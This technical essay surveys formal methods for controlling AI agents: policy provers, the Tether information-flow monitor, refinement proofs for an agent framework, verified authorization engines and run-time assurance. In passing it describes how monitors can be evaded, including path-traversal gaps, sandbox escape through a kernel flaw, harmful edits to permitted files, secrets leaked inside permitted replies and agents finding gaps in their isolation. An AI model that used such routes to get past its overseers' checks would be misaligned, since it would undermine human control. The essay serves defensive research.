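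Information flow, in general, fails the first condition. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file saying that the company is for sale, then pays a supplier on Tuesday. If it would have paid on Tuesday whatever the file said, the supplier learns nothing from the date. If it would have waited until Wednesday had the company not been for sale, the supplier can learn the secret from the date. The actual run is identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only this run can't tell them apart.

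A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property, for example that the agent makes no payments after reading the file. Schneider notes that all monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a policy that implies the desired one but also forbids harmless runs. The most extreme such policy forbids every run and so leaks nothing. In practice, the question is how much harmless work a stricter rule blocks.

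### OpenShell's prover checks one request at a time

The simplest policies are stateless, which means that the answer to a request depends only on the request itself. Such a policy is a formula with a few variables, and a solver (a program that searches for values that make a formula true) can answer questions about it. Suppose a policy for a coding agent has two entries:

Allowed(program, host, port) = (program = curl ∧ host = api.github.com ∧ port = 443) ∨ (program = pip ∧ host ends in ".example.org" ∧ port = 443)

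An administrator wants to know whether the agent can ever reach the payroll server. The solver receives the formula

Allowed(program, host, port) ∧ host = payroll.example.org

and finds that *program* = pip and *port* = 443 make it true. The author of the second entry was thinking of a server for software packages, but the pattern also matches payroll. If the author replaces the pattern with packages.example.org, the formula has no solution. The solver reports this, and its report amounts to a proof that covers every program and every port.

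NVIDIA's prover for OpenShell policies uses the Z3 solver. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presents this kind of reasoning as a way to handle permission changes in long-running agents. *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver*, a proposed code contribution by zredlined, says the prover should determine, for any sandbox, whether data can leave it and whether the agent can write where the policy intends it only to read. Solvers can also compare two policies. If New ∧ ¬Old has no solution, the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused.

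A stateless policy gives the same answer to the same request regardless of when it arrives or what requests came before it. Checking every possible single request therefore covers runs of any length, as the word "ever" in the administrator's question requires, provided that nobody changes the policy in the meantime. However, the check covers only direct connections, so the formula above cannot represent a permitted server forwarding data to payroll.

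For the same reason, a stateless policy can't express the invoice limit, because whether a payment of 40 is acceptable depends on how much the agent has already spent. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced in November 2026 that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, AWS's access-rule language. One reason is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine how they compare. Another is that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, whose decisions can depend on earlier events.

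### Tether: the same command, first allowed and then refused

Tether, a monitor that Google DeepMind described in November 2026, keeps a record of what has happened to each file. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, explain it with a coding agent that may read a company's inventory and may upload status reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but must not upload the inventory. The agent proposes three commands:

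| Command | Label on the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report to GitHub | Public | Allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow; the report's label becomes Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report to GitHub | Sensitive | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a stateless policy has to allow both or refuse both. Tether's rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public. Since copying a file also copies its label, the rule still works if the inventory is copied through several temporary files. The rule also allows the agent to upload a different report that it copied from a public template.

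Tether's security state has three parts:

S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩

Here σ gives the label of each file and network address, with separate labels for attributes such as content and size. T is the label of the agent's working memory, and P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator. In the policy the researchers tested, a label combines a confidentiality level (Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret) with an integrity level (Trusted < Untrusted). ⊔ merges two labels by taking the more restrictive level of each kind. For example, (Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) is (Sensitive, Untrusted).

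Eleven abstract actions change this state or leave it alone:

| Action | Main effect on the state |
|---|---|
| *read*, *recvNet*: the agent takes in data from a file or the network | T becomes T ⊔ the data's label |
| *write*: the agent changes a file | The file's label becomes its old label ⊔ T |
| *create* | The new file's content gets the label T |
| *delete* | The file's labels return to the lowest level |
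| *copy*, *concatenate* | The destination gets the merged labels of the sources |
| *downloadNet*: a network response goes straight into a file | The file gets the label of the network source |
| *sendNet*, *uploadNet*: the agent sends data from its memory or from a file | None |
| *escalatePrivilege* | P changes |

For the last three actions in the table, the policy's decision depends on the state. Copying a file leaves T unchanged because the agent doesn't see the file's contents. An agent can therefore back up a secret file and carry on with other work without the restrictions that reading the file would trigger.

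The labels save a great deal of rule-writing. Dogwood, the AWS policy language mentioned earlier, records past events but keeps no labels on files. A Dogwood rule therefore has to describe the chain of copies that led from the inventory to the upload. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and up to four copies, that is 120. A single rule could instead block the upload of any file written after somebody read the inventory, but it would also block the harmless report made from the template.

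### Twenty-four rules and seven invariants

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules. Seven protect secrets and the integrity of files, six protect system files, ten govern the network and one governs administrator privileges. Tether blocks an action if any rule forbids it. If no rule matches, this policy allows the action, so a missing rule can let a harmful action through. OpenShell instead blocks any connection that its policy doesn't list, even a useful one.

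It is hard to tell what 24 rules and their lists of exceptions guarantee as a whole. The researchers therefore stated seven invariants and proved in Lean that the policy maintains them, from any starting state and over traces of any length:

1. If the agent starts without Secret data, Secret data never reaches it.
2. Once the agent has taken in Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't change its privilege level.
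3. It can't change, create or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
4. Once it has taken in Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't change even the excepted files, unless they are cache files.
5. Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data goes only to local hosts or the application's own services.
6. No data goes to a blocked host.
7. If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can use only those, local hosts and the application's services.

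The core of the first proof is similar to the proof of the invoice limit. T's confidentiality level starts at Sensitive or lower. Of the eleven actions, only *read* and *recvNet* change T, and each has a rule that blocks data labelled Secret. Merging two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive, so T never becomes Secret, however long the run. The invariant also covers the data itself, so the full proof has to show that a copy of a secret file can't get a lower label than the original.

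A language model drafted the proofs and Lean checked them. The prototype also runs the policy directly in Lean, so the proofs cover the same rules it uses to make decisions.

### The step without a proof

The seven invariants concern abstract actions such as *copy* and *uploadNet*, but a real agent runs shell commands, which can start any program on the computer. A component called Isolate has to identify the abstract actions each command performs, and no proof covers this step.

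Isolate runs each command on a disposable layer above the real file system, so the command can finish without changing any real files. As the command runs, it records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. A proxy holds outgoing network requests until they have been checked against the policy. If the policy allows all the inferred actions, Tether saves the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

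System calls may show that a program read file A and then wrote file B, but not whether B now contains anything from A. Isolate treats B as if it does, which can cause false alarms. Missing a copy is worse, because the destination keeps a label that is too low and the policy may then allow an upload that it should refuse, even though all seven theorems would still hold.

Sistla and colleagues test Isolate by fuzzing, or running it on many random inputs. Each test begins with a randomly generated chain of file operations, such as copying the inventory to a temporary file, adding that file to a report and uploading the report. The fuzzer turns the chain into a list of abstract actions, which is correct by construction, and a shell script that carries out each operation by a randomly chosen method. Isolate runs the script and infers its own list of actions. The monitor then processes both lists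 from the same starting state, and the fuzzer compares the decisions and the final labels.

Fuzzing can cover only the methods that someone has put into the generator. The researchers also had another AI model try to get past the monitor. This exposed gaps in Isolate, which they then fixed. The fixes make the step more reliable, but other gaps may remain.

Tether's guarantees rely on a trusted base that includes not only Isolate but also the operating system's kernel, the tool that records system calls, the file layer, the proxy and Lean. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. The system that enforces the policy engine's decisions is therefore too large to satisfy Anderson's third requirement, although the engine itself may be small enough.

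### Results on recorded runs

To test how well this works, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In the benign runs, the agent did only its assigned task, while in the attack runs it also pursued a harmful side task.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to Auto Mode, the language-model judge that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code uses to review commands. They tried it with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

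| | Attacks blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **MonitoringBenchHonest** | | |
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Judge, default rules | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| Judge, given the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| **LinuxArena** | | |
| Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Judge, default rules | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Judge, given the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
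| **Both** | | |
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Judge, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Judge, given the policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether is clearly better on both measures. On LinuxArena, the choice is less obvious because the judge with the policy missed only two attacks and wrongly blocked 46 fewer benign runs than Tether did. However, the judge can give different verdicts on the same run.

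Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that weren't part of the task, and 7 involved hosts that weren't declared for the task. The researchers consider these refusals correct under the policy and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. The other 17 came from the cautious assumption about data flow. A command that searches every file on the computer opens the secret ones too, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and restricts what it does next.

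The perfect score on attacks depends heavily on how the researchers selected the runs. They left out runs that relied on outside services they couldn't imitate or that they couldn't replay from start to finish. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, left a trace that Isolate could capture and had a meaning that Tether models. So the 344 attacks include only those that Tether was equipped to see. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, catching all 344 would support a miss rate below about 0.9%, but only for attacks like these, which nobody had designed to get past Tether.

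A language model proposed versions of the policy, and the team revised them against benchmark traces until the invariants held and the policy no longer blocked too many benign runs. The labels and permitted hosts for each task came from its description, and the team used no information about the side tasks to set them. Still, the policy was tuned on benchmark traces, so its error rates could well be higher on unfamiliar work.

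When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% can mean that most blocked runs are honest. If 10 of 10,000 runs are attacks, a monitor with Tether's rates blocks all 10, along with about 465 honest runs, so about 98% of the runs it blocks are honest. People who see so many false alarms may start approving everything.

### Harmful edits to permitted files

Some attacks break no rule about where data goes. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a rounding error in a payroll program and also replaces an employee's account number with a thief's. Tether records both changes as a *write* to the same file, which the agent has permission to edit. Somebody has to read the new text and know what it should contain to tell the two changes apart.

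Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of the LinuxArena runs required such a reading of content. These appear to be percentages of the replayable runs that they excluded from the main test, and the paper gives no counts. The figures therefore don't show what fraction of all attacks a monitor like Tether would miss. Many of the other excluded runs used background processes or databases, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model. Tether can detect these and refuse them outright, but that also blocks honest tasks that need a database.

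One option is to add a language model that reads the content and assigns it an abstract action, such as "changes payment details". The policy can then include a rule about that action. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then holds only if the model classifies the content correctly, so this approach has the same weakness as a language-model judge.

A different kind of gap arises when the specification has no term for the harmful action. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent reads an email and then replies, unless the sender's address doesn't accept replies. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule, because leaking a password isn't one of the rule's events. A policy that forbids everything it doesn't list would stop a leak through a separate channel, but it wouldn't stop the agent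 from putting the password in the reply, because reading and replying are both listed.

### Agents that divide up their work

The invoice machine and Tether both describe safety in terms of states. Barke and Murali doubt that this suits every system of agents. For example, an agent that has to tidy up a large program may start several sub-agents, which may divide the program differently each time and change its parts in any order. Halfway through, one sub-agent may have renamed a function that another's files still call by the old name. It is hard to find a useful invariant that holds in all these intermediate states, even if the final result is always correct.

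Barke and Murali suggest that a log of events may be a better basis for such specifications. The sub-agents would record their changes in the log, and the rules would govern the order of the entries. For instance, a rule could require a change to a function to come before changes to the code that calls it. They also note that state-based languages such as TLA+ have good tools and suit rules about permissions and resources.

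Their objection hardly applies to the invoice limit, because the variables *spent* and *reserved* belong to the control layer, however many agents propose payments. It matters more for Tether, whose state includes a single label T for the agent's working memory. If an agent reads a secret file and hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the specification must define whether the sub-agent starts with the same label. Giving every sub-agent the most restrictive label in the group would be safe, but one secret file could then stop all their work. Sistla and colleagues leave systems with sub-agents to future work.

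One run can produce different event logs, depending on how events are recorded. Barke and Murali consider a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a file and then lets a sub-agent work on it. One way of logging records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, and another records it after the sub-agent has finished. The run satisfies the rule in the first log and breaks it in the second. A specification based on events therefore has to define exactly which real occurrence produces each log entry.

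## How is running code shown to match its specification?

In the specification of the invoice layer, Approve is a single step that moves money from *reserved* to *spent*. A program needs at least three steps. It writes "80, sending" to disk, sends the order to the bank, and then marks the payment as done and adds 80 to its running total. Suppose the day's total is 900 and the program crashes after sending the order but before marking it as done. When it restarts, it finds the "sending" entry and sends the order again. The bank pays both orders, so 1,060 has left the account. But the program's own total is 980, which matches the model, and every proof about the model is still valid.

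### Refinement

Engineers can rule out such mismatches by proving refinement, which means that every step of the program matches a step its specification allows. The usual method is forward simulation. The engineers first define which states of the program correspond to which states of the specification. In the version that Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply to AI agents, they then prove three conditions:

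1. The two starting states correspond.
2. If two states correspond and the program takes a step, the specification can take a step in response to the same request. The new states correspond again, and the two steps have corresponding effects on the outside world.
3. If the specification's step obeys the safety rule, so does the program's.

A program takes many steps that its specification doesn't mention, such as writing to disk. Each of these matches a "stuttering" step, in which the specification's state stays the same. The table shows the payment of 80 when *spent* in the specification corresponds to the total of all orders the bank has received:

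| Program's step | Total ordered from the bank | Matching step | Spent, reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before) | 900 | | 900, 80 |
| Write "80, sending" to disk | 900 | Stutter | 900, 80 |
| Send the order | 980 | Approve | 980, 0 |
| Crash and restart | 980 | Stutter | 980, 0 |
| Send the order again | 1,060 | None | |

The proof fails at the last row. Nothing is reserved any more, so the specification doesn't allow Approve, and Pay covers only amounts up to 50. One fix is to number every order and have the bank ignore repeats. Sending the order again then changes nothing, so it counts as a stuttering step, but the proof now depends on the bank recognising repeats.

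The result also depends on which states the engineers treat as corresponding. Suppose they equated *spent* with the program's own running total. Sending an order would then leave the specification's state unchanged, and only the final marking would match Approve. A proof that compared only states would succeed even though the account lost 1,060. Condition 2 prevents this by requiring effects to correspond too. The second order is a boundary event with no counterpart in the specification, so the proof would fail.

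Moon and Varshney take their proof style from *IronFleet*, a 2015 paper by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues on systems that run on many computers. IronFleet has three layers, all written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The top layer is a short specification of the whole system, the middle layer describes the messages the computers exchange, and the bottom layer is the code that runs on each computer. TLA+-style state-machine refinement connects the top two layers. Hoare logic, which reasons about what is true before and after each piece of code runs, connects the code to the middle layer. These proofs treat each computer's step as if it happened all at once, and a further argument shows that the overlapping steps of a real run give equivalent results.

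IronFleet verified two working systems this way, including their liveness properties. One keeps identical copies of a program running on several machines, and the other spreads a database over many machines. The work took about 3.7 person-years and needed 7.7 lines of proof for every line of implementation.

### A theorem that covers any AI

Moon and Varshney verify an agentic framework, the software that passes a language model's requests to tools and files. In their Dafny code, the AI is a procedure with no body, declared only to return a value of type Action. The verifier therefore has to allow for every value of that type, which verification researchers call "havoc".

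Their theorem concerns transition systems, which are state machines in which each step involves a boundary event and an action from the set A of those the AI can request. In one step, the system is in state s, the AI requests action a, the layer produces event e, and the new state is s′. A refused request produces an event with no effect. The safety rule

Π(s, a, e, s′)

is a condition on a single step. For the invoice layer it could be that if e is a payment order, the total ordered by the end of the step is at most 1,000.

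Let M be the specification and I the implementation, each with its own version of the rule. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **A1.** Every step of every run of M satisfies Π_M, whatever sequence of actions arrives.
- **A2.** I refines M, in the sense of the three conditions above.

It concludes that every step of every run of I satisfies Π_I, whatever AI chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction and applies to any AI and any run of I that it can produce, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The starting states correspond by condition 1. If the states correspond after i steps, then by condition 2, M has a step with the same action aᵢ, after which the states correspond again. Repeating this gives a run of M with the same actions. A1 covers every sequence of actions, so every step of this run is safe. By condition 3, each step of I is then safe too.

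In this argument, the AI is only a source of actions. An AI that plans a thousand steps ahead produces a sequence of values from A, as does a random number generator, and A1 covers both. Better planning may help an agent find the most harmful permitted sequence, but in the invoice system that sequence still orders at most 1,000 in a day.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. Developers describe an agent as a graph of nodes, and the action that a node returns determines which node runs next. The proof covers the loop that makes these moves, for an interface with four kinds of action. It establishes three invariants:

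- The agent reads files only in its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

An AI pipeline, examined in a later section, wrote the specification and proofs for two example agents. Dafny checked each path through an agent's graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and its compiler then translated the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney also tested the Python program with a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They believe theirs is the first agentic framework with a proof of this kind.

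The proof leaves a trusted base, which consists of everything that must be right for the Python program to be safe but that nobody has proved:

- the safety rule itself
- the definitions of which states and events correspond
- complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's text into a value of type Action
- Dafny's verifier and compiler

The AI's training, prompts and strategy are not on this list.

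### How universal is the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney call their guarantee "universal" and rank it above a sandbox's, which they class as empirical. Their guarantee is universal over sequences of actions, since the theorem covers all of them. But whether a deployed agent is safe also depends on the trusted base, and some of its items are demanding.

The Dafny lemma states the workspace invariant as a text test in which each recorded path must start with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../payroll passes this test. But an operating system interprets ".." as "go up one folder" and opens /payroll. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent can read files outside its workspace while the invariant remains true. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the approved list of tools has a similar weakness if it includes a general shell.

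Complete mediation is harder to secure. Python code can open files and network connections directly, and the theorem doesn't cover tools that do so. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. They cite Copy Fail as evidence that unverified sandboxes are weaker than their method. This Linux kernel flaw let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026. It also counts against their own guarantee, because an agent that escapes the sandbox can bypass the verified loop.

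This weakens their claim that the match between specification and running program doesn't get worse as models improve. They argue that the match is a property of ordinary code. They are right about the code, but a more capable agent is more likely to find an existing gap, as OpenAI's agents did in the controls meant to isolate them. The chance that the theorem's assumptions hold in practice therefore depends on the AI's capability, even though the theorem itself does not.

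Moon and Varshney also state that the theorem concerns a formal state machine, not the running Python program. That state machine doesn't model concurrency, timing or hardware faults. If a Python program built this way handled two requests at once, it could repeat the earlier error in which two payments of 40 both passed the limit check. A rule that payments stop within one second couldn't be written in the model, because it has no clock.

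### The same method at a billion decisions a second

PocketFlow is tiny, and production software can be much harder to verify. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how AWS replaced the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, about a billion times a second. The team wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that it met a specification, and compiled it to Java. The new engine went into service in 2024 and is three times as fast as the old one.

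One part of the engine decides whether a name matches a pattern such as photo-*.jpg. The specification defines matching in about ten lines, but following that definition literally can take exponential time. The implementation is 220 lines long, half of them for the proof, and its running time grows only with the square of the input's length. Dafny proves that the two give the same answer for every pattern and name. This is a simpler form of refinement, in which one call to the program corresponds to one evaluation of the specification.

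The project took four years. Specifications, proofs and assumptions about Java's libraries came to 13,127 lines, compared with 2,751 lines of implementation. At one stage, most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team reduced the problem by rewriting the most fragile proofs to rely less on the automatic solver.

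Only about a third of the effort went into the specification, implementation and proofs. Another third went into a new compiler, because Dafny's own compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The new compiler has no proof of correctness, and tests with random programs found several bugs in it.

The last third went into testing, mostly to check whether the specification was right. The team ran the new engine beside the old one on real requests and compared their answers. This exposed seven mismatches, all caused by errors in the specification. For example, the team had left milliseconds out of dates to simplify the proofs, which sometimes changed the decision. The proofs couldn't have revealed these errors, because the code matched the specification. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

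### Generating code from the architecture

A proof about one program doesn't show that other programs on the same computer have to go through it. BriefCASE, a set of tools from Collins Aerospace and its partners, therefore starts from the whole architecture. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on a surveillance drone with old, untrusted route-planning software. The planner is in much the same position as an AI agent, because the drone needs its proposals but can't rely on them.

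The engineers describe the drone's mission computer in the architecture language AADL. BriefCASE then adds filters that pass only well-formed messages, and a monitor that raises an alert if a route enters a forbidden area. AGREE, the contract checker from the section on interfaces, checks that the components' contracts fit together. The tools then produce the software in three steps:

1. They generate each filter and monitor from its contract, with a proof that the compiled program has exactly the contract's meaning.
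2. They generate the code that connects the components and the settings for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs from its security properties down to its binary code.
3. A solver proves that the settings contain every connection in the architecture and no others.

The planner runs in a virtual machine, and seL4 lets it reach the rest of the drone only through the filter. Proofs therefore support the assumption that the planner cannot bypass the filter, whereas Moon and Varshney have to rely on a sandbox. If a later design change adds a way around the filter, the tools detect it.

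Engineers with no experience of formal methods used BriefCASE to connect wireless tablets to the avionics of a CH-47F military helicopter. They finished on time and within budget, with some help from the researchers in writing contracts. But less was proved about the helicopter's software than about the drone's. The engineers wrote the network adapters by hand because ordinary networking software was too complicated to generate, and nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for the helicopter's processor.

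Timing is another gap. Designers have to use testing or separate analysis to find out how long each component needs, and the early estimates for the helicopter's monitors were too optimistic. The generated filters also reclaim memory automatically, which makes their timing less predictable.

### Running the specification, or testing against it

Another approach is to run the specification itself as the monitor, as Tether's prototype does with its Lean policy. There is then no separate implementation that could diverge from the specification. The compiler and the code that translates real events into the specification's terms must still be correct.

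This works only if a computer can execute the specification quickly enough. A TLA+ specification defines which steps are allowed, and usually gives no efficient way to compute one. AWS's ten-line definition of pattern matching is executable, but some patterns would make it far too slow for production.

Cedar, AWS's access-rule language, has a model written in Lean and production code written in Rust. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was faster in tests, taking a median of 6 microseconds to make a decision while the production code took 10. AWS still uses the Rust version because few programmers know Lean, and Lean lacks many useful libraries and compiles to C code that is hard to debug. C also lacks Rust's protection against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

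AWS instead proves properties of the Lean model and tests whether the Rust code behaves like it. One proved property is that a request is refused whenever any rule forbids it. The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines for the corresponding production code. The tests use a method called differential testing, in which a program generates millions of random policies and requests, gives them to both the model and the Rust code, and reports any difference. Each test runs for six hours a day.

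| How AWS found the bug | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 |

The direct tests check, for instance, that writing a policy out as text and reading it back gives the same policy. When the Lean model and the running code differ, either could be wrong. In at least one of the ten cases, the error was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid form of internet address.

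Proof and testing caught different problems. One of the four bugs in the first row could make the validator, which checks policies for errors before use, run forever. Lean requires a proof that every function finishes, and trying to write that proof exposed the bug. Random testing had missed it because inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator was unlikely to produce, three needed malformed inputs that it didn't systematically produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the nine was in the Rust code that checks group membership, which Cedar uses to apply a rule to all interns, for example. A proof that the Rust code matched the model would have ruled out that error. In 2024, the team judged that tools for proving Rust code correct couldn't yet handle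 a program like Cedar.

Random inputs can also be less varied than they look. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the conditions in policies were simply "true" or "false", so they tested almost nothing. A new generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

### Comparing runs of the program with the model

Many teams have a TLA+ model and a program that other people wrote years ago. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case in ZooKeeper, a widely used Java system that keeps several servers' copies of important data consistent. When a server accepts a new leader, the protocol requires it to update the leader's term number and its own history of changes in one indivisible step. The Java code updates the number first, so a server that crashes before updating the history has the new number without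 the matching data, and the cluster can then lose data. This is the same kind of error as the double payment.

The researchers describe three kinds of gap between models and code:

- The model treats several actions as one indivisible step, although a crash can interrupt them.
- The model puts actions in a fixed order, although different threads of the program perform them and may finish in any order.
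- The model leaves out steps that the program takes, such as acknowledging a message.

They also found that the TLA+ specifications of five other systems, including MongoDB and etcd, often leave out concurrency within a single machine.

To measure the effect of such gaps, Ouyang and colleagues checked one version of ZooKeeper with models of increasing detail. All three models in the table simplify leader election in the same way, and each search allowed up to two crashes and two network failures.

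| Model | Time | States explored | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indivisible steps, as in the earlier specification | 12 min 20 s | 17.6 million | None in a complete search |
| Separate updates of the number and the history | 1 min 15 s | 2.2 million | A later term can lack earlier data |
| Separate threads as well | 11 s | 77,179 | Two servers' histories can conflict |

A complete search of the least detailed model found no errors, even though the program could lose data. In a later version of ZooKeeper, the researchers found six severe bugs, five of which they could not have found without the more detailed models. They kept the searches short by modelling in detail only the part of the system they were examining.

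A more detailed model is useful only if it describes the real program. To check this, the researchers generate random runs of the model and force ZooKeeper to follow them, controlling when each thread may proceed. They compare the program's variables with the model's. A match shows that the program can do what the model does in those runs. Safety also requires that the model allow everything the program does, which replaying the model's runs can't establish. In the invoice example, no run of the model crashes halfway through Approve, so no replay would lead to the double payment.

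The developers of etcd and of another system, CCF, work in the opposite direction by recording what the program does and checking whether the model allows it. A recording of the invoice program could expose the double payment, since it would contain two orders for one approval, but only if the program crashed at the right moment during the recording and logged each order when sending it. A log of completed payments would contain only one. If the recording came from normal operation, the check would find the error only after the money had gone. A test can instead kill the program between each step and the next, and use a simulated bank to receive the orders.

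Trace checking takes much less work than a full proof. Each revision of the ZooKeeper model took one person who knew both TLA+ and the code between 8 and 40 hours. Ouyang and colleagues also used the models to check four proposed fixes, and found an error in each within five minutes. Their own fix, which is now part of ZooKeeper, changes the protocol as well as the code. The protocol no longer requires the two updates to be indivisible, but the server must save the history before it updates the number.

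The invoice model could change in the same way. Its author could split Approve into recording, sending and marking, add a possible crash between them, and count every order the bank receives. A model checker would then find a way to break the limit in five steps: hold 1,000, record it, send it, crash, and send it again.

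## How can a simple verified controller protect a system run by a neural network?

A control layer for a moving machine needs an alternative action, and it has to begin that action while there is still room for it to work. The invoice layer protects the company by refusing payments, but refusing commands wouldn't protect a car travelling at 20 m/s, because the car would keep moving without them.

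The alternative is run-time assurance. Its classic version is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In this architecture, an unverified controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A backup controller is less capable but simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor checks the machine's state, and a switch gives control to the backup before the machine crosses a safety limit.

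The unverified controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which an F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then levelled the wings and pulled up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue didn't depend on why the pilot had failed to pull up, just as the invoice proof doesn't depend on how the agent works.

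### The backup must still be able to work

Every such design relies on the invariant that the backup can still keep the system safe from every state in which the network keeps control. Requiring only that a car hasn't hit a wall is too weak. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour still meets that requirement, but no controller can prevent the crash. The condition "spent is at most 1,000" had the same problem in the invoice proof.

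Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s towards a wall and its backup brakes at b = 5 m/s². It stops in

v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 m

Now suppose that the switch takes T = 0.3 seconds to act, and that the network may accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s² in the meantime. The gap has to cover the distance travelled during the delay, plus the braking distance from the higher speed:

vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

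| Conditions | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, no delay | 0 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Dry road, 0.3-second delay | 6.1 m | 42.4 m | 48.5 m |
| Wet road (b = 3 m/s²), 0.3-second delay | 6.1 m | 70.7 m | 76.8 m |

If the monitor switches no later than 48.5 m from the wall on a dry road, the car still has its full braking distance when the brakes engage. From then on, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the car stops in time. The only fact about the network that this proof uses is its greatest acceleration, 2 m/s². The 0.3-second delay must include both the interval between the monitor's checks and the time the brakes need to respond.

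On a wet road, the same car with the same software hits the wall at about 13 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it is about a car that brakes at 5 m/s², so it no longer applies.

The designer could require 77 m in all weather, but this would take control from the network far too early on dry days. The car could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the threshold. But if it drives onto a wet patch with a gap of 60 m, it goes from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one even if the network makes no mistake. To prevent this, the monitor would need data on the patch before the car reached it.

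A common kind of monitor uses the wrong invariant. It simulates the network's next few moments and switches to the verified controller if the simulation ends in a collision. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this policy doesn't guarantee safety. At a steady 20 m/s, a monitor that simulates one second ahead finds no collision until the wall is 20 m away, which is half the braking distance. The monitor should switch when the simulation leaves the set of recoverable states, which happens well before the simulation reaches the wall.

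### Switching, filtering and the price of caution

A switch lets the network drive freely and then brakes hard. A filter instead changes each command as little as safety requires. Many filters use a barrier function, which measures how far the system is from trouble. For the car, ignoring the delay, it can be the spare distance

h = gap − v²/(2b)

The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

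The less spare distance remains, the more slowly the car may use it up, so h never falls below zero. For an acceleration u, this works out as

u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s on a dry road, the limits are:

| Gap | Spare distance | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² (more than the network can request) |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
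| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The ride is smoother, but the filter starts to restrict the network at 68 m. Raising γ to 4 reduces that distance to 47 m but makes the braking more abrupt. Barrier functions are also hard to construct for complicated machines. Miller and colleagues note that this is especially true when nobody knows the unsafe states in advance.

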